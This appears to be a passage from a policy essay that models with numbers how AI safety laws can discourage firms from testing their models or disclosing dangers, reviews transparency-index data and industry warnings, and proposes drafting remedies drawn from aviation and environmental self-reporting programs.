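This assumes that a firm that is caught pays the penalty but still avoids the duties. If getting caught also brings the duties, a firm caught hiding the danger loses $70 million instead of $50 million, and the break-even chance of being caught falls to 15/70, or about 21%. When fines are small, imposing the duties late deters firms far more than the fine does, so even the $1 million penalty might work, though only if the government caught more than about 71% of offenders.

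Larkfield may also worry about a restriction like the one on Anthropic's models. It earns $900 million a year, so 18 days without sales would cost it about $44 million. If naming the danger raised the chance of such a shutdown by ten percentage points, the net cost of candor would rise from $15 million to $19.4 million. With the $50 million penalty, the chance of getting caught would have to exceed 39% for silence to cost more than candor.

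#### Letting the firm choose whether to test

Now suppose Larkfield hasn't tested yet. A test costs $1 million and has a 40% chance of finding the danger. A clean result would bring in $6 million of business. The law punishes firms only for hiding what they know, so a firm that never tests pays no penalty.

If Larkfield tests and publishes whatever it finds, its expected result in millions of dollars is

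−1 + (0.6 × 6) − (0.4 × 15) = −3.4

If it tests and hides any bad result, it expects

−1 + (0.6 × 6) − (0.4 × 50*p*) = 2.6 − 20*p*

| Chance of getting caught | Test, hide bad news | Test, publish everything | Don't test | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +$0.6 million | −$3.4 million | $0 | Test and hide |
| 20% | −$1.4 million | −$3.4 million | $0 | Don't test |
| 40% | −$5.4 million | −$3.4 million | $0 | Don't test |

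Larkfield stops testing once the chance of being caught hiding results exceeds 13%, but a firm that already knew of the danger wouldn't name it until that chance reached 30%. So if the government got steadily better at catching firms that hide results, Larkfield would first hide its results and then stop testing, without ever naming the danger.

The numbers are invented, and they leave out the value of fixing what a test finds, which is an important reason to test. If finding the danger let Larkfield prevent accidents that would otherwise cost it $10 million in damages, testing would be worth another $4 million on average (0.4 × 10). Larkfield would then test whatever the chance of getting caught, and would publish a bad result if that chance exceeded 30%. Liability for accidents can therefore restore the incentive to test, as long as a firm can't escape the damages by pleading ignorance.

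The result also changes if Larkfield owes the $20 million in duties whatever it says, because the duties then don't affect its choice. Naming the danger earns $5 million in trust, and testing and publishing earns an expected $4.6 million, so Larkfield does both without any threat of a penalty.

### What AI firms publish

The best long-running measure of what AI companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023. They score companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a developer discloses the computing power it used, its risk evaluations, or how many people use its model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes all three editions.

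| Edition | Average score | Top score | Companies scored | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 54 | 10 | Researchers searched public sources |
| May 2024 | 58 | 85 | 14 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 41 | 95 | 13 | Seven submitted reports; researchers gathered information on six |

The drop from 58 to 41 is consistent with new laws making companies cautious. Meta's score fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also found that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before.

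But the two scores measure different things. The researchers replaced many indicators in 2025 and made others harder to satisfy, so a company that published exactly as much as before could have lost points. The method also explains part of the 2024 rise, because companies could reveal new facts in the reports they submitted, and on average they did so for about 17 indicators.

Some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its flagship model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but it disclosed no such figure in 2025. That amount is above the EU's guideline for a general-purpose model and far below its threshold for systemic risk. Nothing public suggests that the company dropped the figure to avoid showing which side of a legal line it was on, though it might have. It still had one of the three highest scores.

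#### Which subjects companies avoid

The subjects that companies avoid are better evidence of their motives than the average score is. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to disclose risk evaluations and are most secretive about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects on the economy. If fear of extra duties were the main cause of secrecy, risk findings should be among the things companies disclose least. In 2023, every company was opaque about risks, among other subjects. By 2025, several developers had said that their models needed safeguards against biological misuse before release. Companies seem to have become more open about danger while lawmakers were writing the frontier laws, although the comparison is rough because the indicators changed.

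Other motives explain most of the secrecy reasonably well. A developer that lists its training data helps its rivals, and may also help authors who want to sue it. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. The threat of such lawsuits discourages disclosure, but it comes from copyright law, not from how safety laws define the AI systems they cover. Secrecy about compute is harder to interpret, because several of the new laws take effect at a certain level of compute. But companies were already secretive about compute in October 2023, before any of those laws existed.

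Usage data fits the legal explanation better. A firm that reports how many children or people in crisis use its chatbot may create duties for itself or supply evidence against itself. But the same figures are valuable to competitors, and the index can't show whether a firm withholds them for legal or commercial reasons.

Customers matter as well. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which often want documentation before they buy. For such a firm facing Larkfield's choice, trust may be worth much more than $5 million. IBM, which scored 95, also has little to fear from the frontier laws because its models are far smaller than those the laws cover. The five companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing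 score but see little reward for a very high one.

#### What the risk reports leave out

A published score is of limited use without the method used to produce it. Wan and colleagues found that companies often reveal too little about how they evaluate their models for outsiders to repeat the tests. Only some let outside evaluators examine a model before release. A model can score well without having the skill being tested if the answers were in its training data, yet no company adequately discloses how much of a test was in that data (*train-test overlap*).

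These omissions make light testing hard to detect. If Morrow publishes its 35% without saying it allowed one attempt per task, a reader can't tell that Larkfield's 60% describes the same model. Morrow would get credit for disclosing an evaluation but lose a point on the separate reproducibility indicator.

The index also can't show whether firms are testing less, because it only credits risk evaluations that a developer both runs and publishes. A firm that tested and hid the results gets the same zero as one that never tested. In Dye's theory, silent firms are protected because outsiders can't tell these two cases apart. Direct evidence about testing is scarce. Karnofsky's account of the pressure on Anthropic to deny that its models had dangerous abilities comes closest, but it concerns a voluntary policy, not a law.

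### Warnings after June 2026

The latest of these scores came out six months before the government restricted Anthropic's models, so they can't reflect any reaction to the restriction. No one seems to have published a comparison of what developers disclosed before and after June 2026. The available evidence is a handful of prominent cases, and most of them count against the idea that companies began disclosing less.

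In July, OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face break-in, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed mandatory risk assessments and giving the government power to block risky training. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

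These cases make it very unlikely that the restriction silenced the industry. They are weaker evidence about the kind of candor that can bring a firm extra duties. The employees signed as individuals and warned about AI development in general. A firm can endorse such a letter without revealing any test results, and no scope definition covers a model because its maker's staff are worried about the future. Amodei's essays are also mostly about the industry and the laws he wants. OpenAI's account is better evidence because it described what particular models had done. But the incident involved another company that could have disclosed it, so OpenAI had less to gain by hiding it.

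Anthropic and OpenAI also had less to lose than most firms by naming risks. Both were already large frontier developers under SB 53, and officials were already watching them closely, so another warning probably added little to their duties. Anthropic has built much of its reputation on safety and might have lost customers and staff if it had stopped warning about risks. A smaller developer that no law yet covers would risk more by naming a danger and would gain less attention. Any chilling effect is most likely among such firms, and the index includes few of them.

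A useful study would compare several kinds of disclosure, because each possible reason for disclosing less should affect different subjects. Commercial secrecy would mostly reduce what firms publish about data, compute and model design. Fear of extra duties would reduce what they publish about dangerous abilities, failed safeguards and risky uses, and might leave the rest unchanged. A firm using danger as advertising would keep describing its model's impressive hacking skills but say less about successful jailbreaks. Researchers could score reports from the six months before and after June 12, 2026, on fixed indicators for each subject. They would also have to account for changes in the models, since newer and stronger models give an honest developer more dangers to report.

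Even that study would cover only what firms wrote down. To learn whether firms test less, researchers would need internal records showing, for example, how many hazardous tasks each firm ran, how many attempts it allowed and how many staff it assigned, for models of similar size before and after the restriction. Developers rarely publish those figures, and a firm that had cut its testing to avoid a bad result would be the least likely to release them.

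## How could a law be drafted so that naming a risk does not add duties?

Legislators can remove the incentive for AI firms to test or publish less to avoid extra duties, though nobody has measured how much firms have cut back for this reason. They can base coverage on facts that don't depend on what a firm says, give every model the same test, or stop officials from using a firm's own report against it. Most of these remedies reduce accuracy or cost money.

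### Cover the firm instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI companies as whole entities, regardless of what their individual models can do. Its sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. American law already regulates banks and insurers largely this way, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky.

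One of their reasons is that developers would have "quite perverse incentives" to avoid investigating and disclosing a model's dangerous properties if those properties triggered the law. Under their approach, a covered developer might have to report at regular intervals any major new capability it had found in any of its models. Finding a capability wouldn't create this duty, because the developer would already have it.

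Under the sample wording, how a firm describes its own work can still matter a little. The wording counts research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of building models with broad abilities comparable to or beyond a typical person's. If Larkfield announces that it is building such a model, its aim is express, but if Morrow describes identical work as improving its assistant, an official has to argue that the aim was foreseeable. Legislators could avoid that argument by counting all spending on general-purpose models, whatever the aim.

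Larkfield and Morrow, the two invented firms with identical models, have each spent $2 billion on AI over three years, or about $667 million a year. A trigger of $1 billion a year would treat them equally by covering neither, although each has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A trigger low enough to cover both would also cover some firms with less advanced models.

Companies might also split their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already see through such arrangements in banking and labor law, and that so few firms work at the frontier that splitting would be obvious. Accounting choices may be harder to police. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could hide much of their work if they didn't have to count repeated computation and abandoned branches of development. A spending rule should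 therefore explicitly count failed experiments.

The more serious objection to using spending as the trigger is that a small firm may one day build something very dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. Spending works well as a trigger for general duties such as reporting and security, but it can't be the only rule if dangerous abilities become cheap to build.

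### Give every model the same test

Officials may reasonably want stricter safeguards for a model that can break into computers than for one that can't. They can use spending or compute to decide which models to test, and then test all of them in the same way. Neither step depends on what a firm has found or published. Uniform testing addresses the problem of light testing, which let Morrow report 35% for a model that scored 60% at Larkfield. The National Security Agency's benchmark provides some of this uniform testing for cyber skills, but developers choose whether to submit a model before release.

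The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a shared definition based on relevant capabilities, in consultation with industry. An article in Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organization (SRO) that could write the definition instead. An SRO is an industry body, supervised by the government, whose rules legally bind its members. All frontier developers would have to follow its rules, and could appeal to the supervisor and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body. A captured SRO might well choose a test that is too easy, which would weaken safety, but it would not penalize candor because the test would be equally easy for Larkfield and Morrow.

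Testing mostly takes skilled staff and computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier. If each finished four models a year, testers would have to check 20 to 40 models annually for every danger on their list. *Trust but Verify* says California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

Common tests also work better for some dangers than for others. Testers can see whether a model got into a protected server, but researchers disagree about whether laboratory tests of deception predict how a model will behave elsewhere. For dangers like deception, a law might work better if it required every large developer to investigate and report, without imposing heavier duties for a particular result.

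### Make vague promises less attractive

Under neutral coverage, Morrow could still write a safety framework that only promises to "consider appropriate measures". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants legislators to set minimum requirements. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that the top three developers have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented it. It also says that no law or proposal requires a developer's practices to address the risks adequately. That seems slightly too strong, since under the FRONTIER Act licensed verifiers would examine this for the very largest developers. ARI (2026) published a longer blueprint in August.

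Legislators could build on existing laws and codes, which CSIS finds already agree on several subjects, including identifying dangerous capabilities, reducing the risk they pose and protecting model weights. Most of these laws and codes lack a rule about how specific a developer has to be.

A law could give developers a good reason to be precise by setting strict defaults. Each developer would choose its own test, danger level and response, but the law would impose a strict standard version of any it left out. If Morrow didn't say what it would do about a model that completed half the hazardous tasks, the default might require it to delay release until a regulator approved its safeguards. An outdated default would also do less harm than an outdated mandate, because a developer could replace it with its own choice.

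Larkfield might still have more duties than Morrow if it promised more than the minimum. Legislators could fine firms only for falling below the minimum, and require only a prompt public explanation when a firm abandons a stricter promise. The public would lose some assurance that stricter promises will last. But under SB 53 a developer can already delete such a promise before it applies, so the loss may be small.

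### Presume coverage and penalize false denials

A law can also cover every model above a neutral threshold and let developers prove that theirs should be exempt. Naming a danger then adds no duties, because the firm already has them. It can still hurt the firm's chance of an exemption. The EU's rebuttal procedure and early drafts of SB 1047 both favor a developer that tested lightly for this reason.

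The law could list the tests for an exemption, set the conditions for running them, and keep the duties in force until an official confirmed the result. Larkfield and Morrow would then both have to allow ten attempts per task, and neither would qualify for the exemption.

A false denial also has to cost more than it saves. Suppose the duties cost $20 million, the chance of detection is *p*, and a firm that officials catch pays a penalty *F* as well as the duties. In millions of dollars, lying doesn't pay if

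*p*(*F* + 20) > 20

If officials catch one offender in four, the penalty must exceed $60 million to deter firms. A $1 million penalty, SB 53's maximum for one violation, would work only if officials caught more than 95% of offenders. A fine of 3% of turnover, the EU's limit for providers of general-purpose models, would be $27 million for a firm with Larkfield's revenue and would work only if officials caught more than about 43%.

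Under this approach, developers of large but harmless models must pay for tests and meet legal duties while they wait. That is easier to justify for reporting duties than for a ban on release.

### Protect firms that report their own problems

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, give the economic argument for treating people who report themselves more leniently. In their basic model, the authorities examine people with probability *p* and impose a sanction *s* on anyone they find has done something harmful. They also offer a smaller, certain sanction *r* to anyone who reports the act first, and set it so that

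*r* = *ps*

If a firm faces a 20% chance of a $50 million penalty, *r*, the penalty for reporting itself, is $10 million. A firm that has broken the rule loses nothing on average by reporting itself. A firm deciding whether to break the rule expects to pay $10 million whether or not it would report, so the offer doesn't weaken deterrence. The authorities save money because they don't have to examine firms that report themselves. If 30 firms out of 100 break the rule and report it, and officials examine a fifth of the rest, they carry out 14 examinations instead of 20. Firms that dislike risk also benefit because they pay a known amount instead of risking the larger penalty.

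The discount for self-reporting has to be the right size, because if firms that reported themselves paid nothing, more of them would break the rule. The model assumes that people know what they have done, so it applies poorly to a firm that has never tested its AI system.

Lower fines don't solve the whole problem for AI firms, because the cost of candor is mostly extra duties and restrictions. In the earlier example, naming a danger brought Larkfield $20 million in duties and $5 million in business, a net cost of $15 million. Waiving every fine would leave that cost unchanged. For testing and publishing to be as good for Larkfield as not testing, the net cost would have to fall to $6.5 million:

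−1 + (0.6 × 6) − (0.4 × 6.5) = 0

Protection for firms that report their own risks is useful only if it limits what officials can do with a report as well as how much they can fine the firm.

#### Pilots who report mistakes

American aviation limits how safety reports can be used against the people who file them. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report safety problems to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that the agency will not use these reports, or information derived from them, in enforcement, except where they concern crimes or accidents.

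If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it can still make a formal finding against the pilot. But it waives the fine or license suspension if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot filed a report within ten days. The waiver doesn't apply to crimes, accidents or incompetence, or to anyone with another violation in the previous five years.

Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, describes an FAA program that ran from 1968 to 1971 and at first gave immunity to people who reported near misses. The FAA withdrew immunity after about a year, reports fell dramatically, and it abandoned the program. In 1975 it started another program that again waived punishment, but the aviation community distrusted the agency. Reports increased about tenfold when NASA took over. Reporters seem to have cared about who received their reports as well as about immunity. Much of this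 evidence comes from testimony by pilots' and controllers' groups, which wanted to keep the immunity.

Some people abused this protection, which at first covered everybody involved in an incident if one person reported it. In 1979, FAA administrator Langhorne Bond complained that an airline had given its pilots blank forms to file whenever they might have broken a rule. He also said immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots over two years, during which the agency completed 324. The chairman of the responsible congressional subcommittee blamed many of the blocked cases on the FAA's own procedures. Under the compromise that followed, only the person who files a report gets the waiver. The FAA also has a program that forgoes civil penalties for companies that report and correct their own violations.

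An AI law could similarly send reports to a body that has no authority over releases. But a developer's report is much harder to anonymize than a pilot's. If only three firms have a model that could carry out a certain attack, officials may guess which one reported it.

#### Companies that audit their own pollution

In the 1980s, companies that checked their own compliance with environmental law faced a problem like Larkfield's, because an audit could produce written proof that they knew of a violation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responded by reducing penalties. EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) divides a penalty into the money a company saved by breaking the rule and an additional amount meant as punishment. A company that meets nine conditions doesn't pay the additional amount. If it meets all of them except finding the violation through a systematic audit or compliance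 program, it pays a quarter of that amount.

To qualify for a reduced penalty under the EPA's policy, a company must, among other conditions, report the violation within 21 days, normally correct it within 60, and not have committed a similar one at the same site in the past three years. Violations that cause serious harm don't qualify. Suppose a company saved $2 million by breaking a rule and would ordinarily face a further $8 million penalty. It would pay $2 million if a systematic audit found the problem, $4 million if it found the problem by chance, and $10 million without the policy. Because the EPA can still collect the savings, a company can't profit by breaking the rule and then confessing.

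The EPA gives no credit for violations that a company finds through monitoring the law already requires. Drafters of an AI law would need to be careful with this condition. If the law required a long list of model tests, little of what developers found would qualify for credit. But limiting credit to discoveries beyond the required tests would reward firms for looking further.

Nearly 28,000 facilities used the policy between 1995 and 2020, according to EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication, and the EPA refused relief because of serious harm or danger fewer than a dozen times. But the number of users doesn't show how much good the policy did. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared 551 companies that used it with 551 other violators. Large companies were more likely to use the policy, and companies tended to use it for violations of reporting rules rather than for more serious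 violations involving emissions or permits.

More encouragingly, Toffel and Short (2011) found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. In an earlier version of the study, they found strong evidence of improvement at facilities with clean records and none at those with worse histories. A similar policy for AI might mainly attract developers that were already careful.

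#### Keeping the audit secret

Many states went further than the EPA. *Privilege by Design* (Hester 2022) counts 27 that have enacted audit privilege or immunity laws, though at least four later repealed their laws or let them expire. A privilege generally keeps an audit report away from regulators and out of court, while immunity protects a company from penalties for violations it discloses.

The best available test of state environmental audit laws found no benefit. Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*..., describe a survey of 988 manufacturing facilities. In states with such laws, 78% of facilities audited themselves, compared with 80% in states with neither a law nor an audit policy. Among the facilities that audited, 28% in states with laws had disclosed a violation they found, compared with 29% in states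 with neither. About 90% of all facilities said that finding and fixing violations before inspectors found them was a very important reason to audit.

Stoner and Miller worked for the EPA, which opposed these laws and paid for the survey but didn't write the questions. The survey covered only facilities with major permits, most of which already audited, so it is weak evidence about firms that had never looked for problems. Hester says comprehensive data are still lacking. Even so, the survey suggests that secrecy adds little when companies expect inspections. AI developers have had much less reason to expect them, so protection might matter more, but inspections might also do more good.

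The main objection to a privilege is that it can hide wrongdoing. The EPA argues that a privilege shields evidence from investigators and denies information to people injured by a violation. ALEC's *Environmental Audit Privilege and Qualified Disclosure Act*, a model bill from a group that drafts legislation for the states, tries to prevent this by excluding companies that willfully or repeatedly break the law. It also lets a judge examine a disputed report in private, but somebody has to know that the report exists before they can ask for this.

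Fair-lending law handles this better. Since 1996, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act have protected some of the tests that lenders run on themselves, such as sending people of different races to ask for the same loan. Regulators and rejected applicants can't use the results to prove discrimination if the lender takes appropriate action to correct likely violations. They can still use ordinary loan files and find out whether the lender ran a test and what method it used. A similar rule would let officials discover that Morrow allowed only one attempt per task.

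But a lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses the results to the public. An AI law that copied the privilege with that condition would encourage developers to test but give them a new reason not to publish. Lenders also lose the privilege if they use the results to defend themselves. That condition is worth keeping, because a firm shouldn't be able to cite its good results while hiding the bad ones.

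### Two versions of one clause

Suppose legislators want extra safeguards for models that can carry out serious cyberattacks. The first version of their clause depends on the developer's own assessment:

> The safeguards in this Act apply to any model that its developer has assessed as able to carry out a serious cyberattack.

The second version doesn't:

> (1) This Act applies to any developer that, together with its affiliates, spent more than $500 million on AI research and development in the previous calendar year.
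>
> (2) Before a developer releases a model, the Agency shall give the model the standard cyber test, with the same tasks, tools and number of attempts for every model.
>
> (3) The safeguards apply to any model that completes at least half of the tasks.
>
> (4) The Agency shall not use a developer's own assessment as evidence under subsection (3). The Agency may use the assessment to improve the standard test, and shall then give the improved test to every developer's models.

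Under the first version, Larkfield's model needs the safeguards because Larkfield allowed ten attempts per task, the model scored 60%, and Larkfield wrote that it could carry out a serious attack. Morrow's identical model doesn't need them because Morrow allowed one attempt per task, the model scored 35%, and Morrow concluded that it couldn't carry out such an attack.

Under the second version, both firms spend enough for the Act to apply. If the standard test allows ten attempts, each model should complete about 60 of the 100 tasks. The chance that either would fall below 50 through bad luck is less than one in a thousand, so both need the safeguards.

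If the standard test allowed only one attempt, both models would score about 35% and avoid the duties. Larkfield could then show the Agency the results of allowing ten attempts, and under subsection (4) the Agency could improve the test and apply it to both firms. Larkfield would then have duties because of its disclosure, but Morrow would have the same ones. Larkfield might still keep quiet if it expected the burden of the duties to outweigh the trust it would gain, but it wouldn't have to worry that disclosure would put it at a disadvantage to Morrow.

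The second version is also slower, which matters if Larkfield reports that its model is already attacking hospitals. Legislators could add an emergency power to pause a model for 14 days based on its developer's report. During the pause, the Agency would have to test comparable models from other developers, and it could extend the pause only if it applied the same restriction to every model that showed the same danger.
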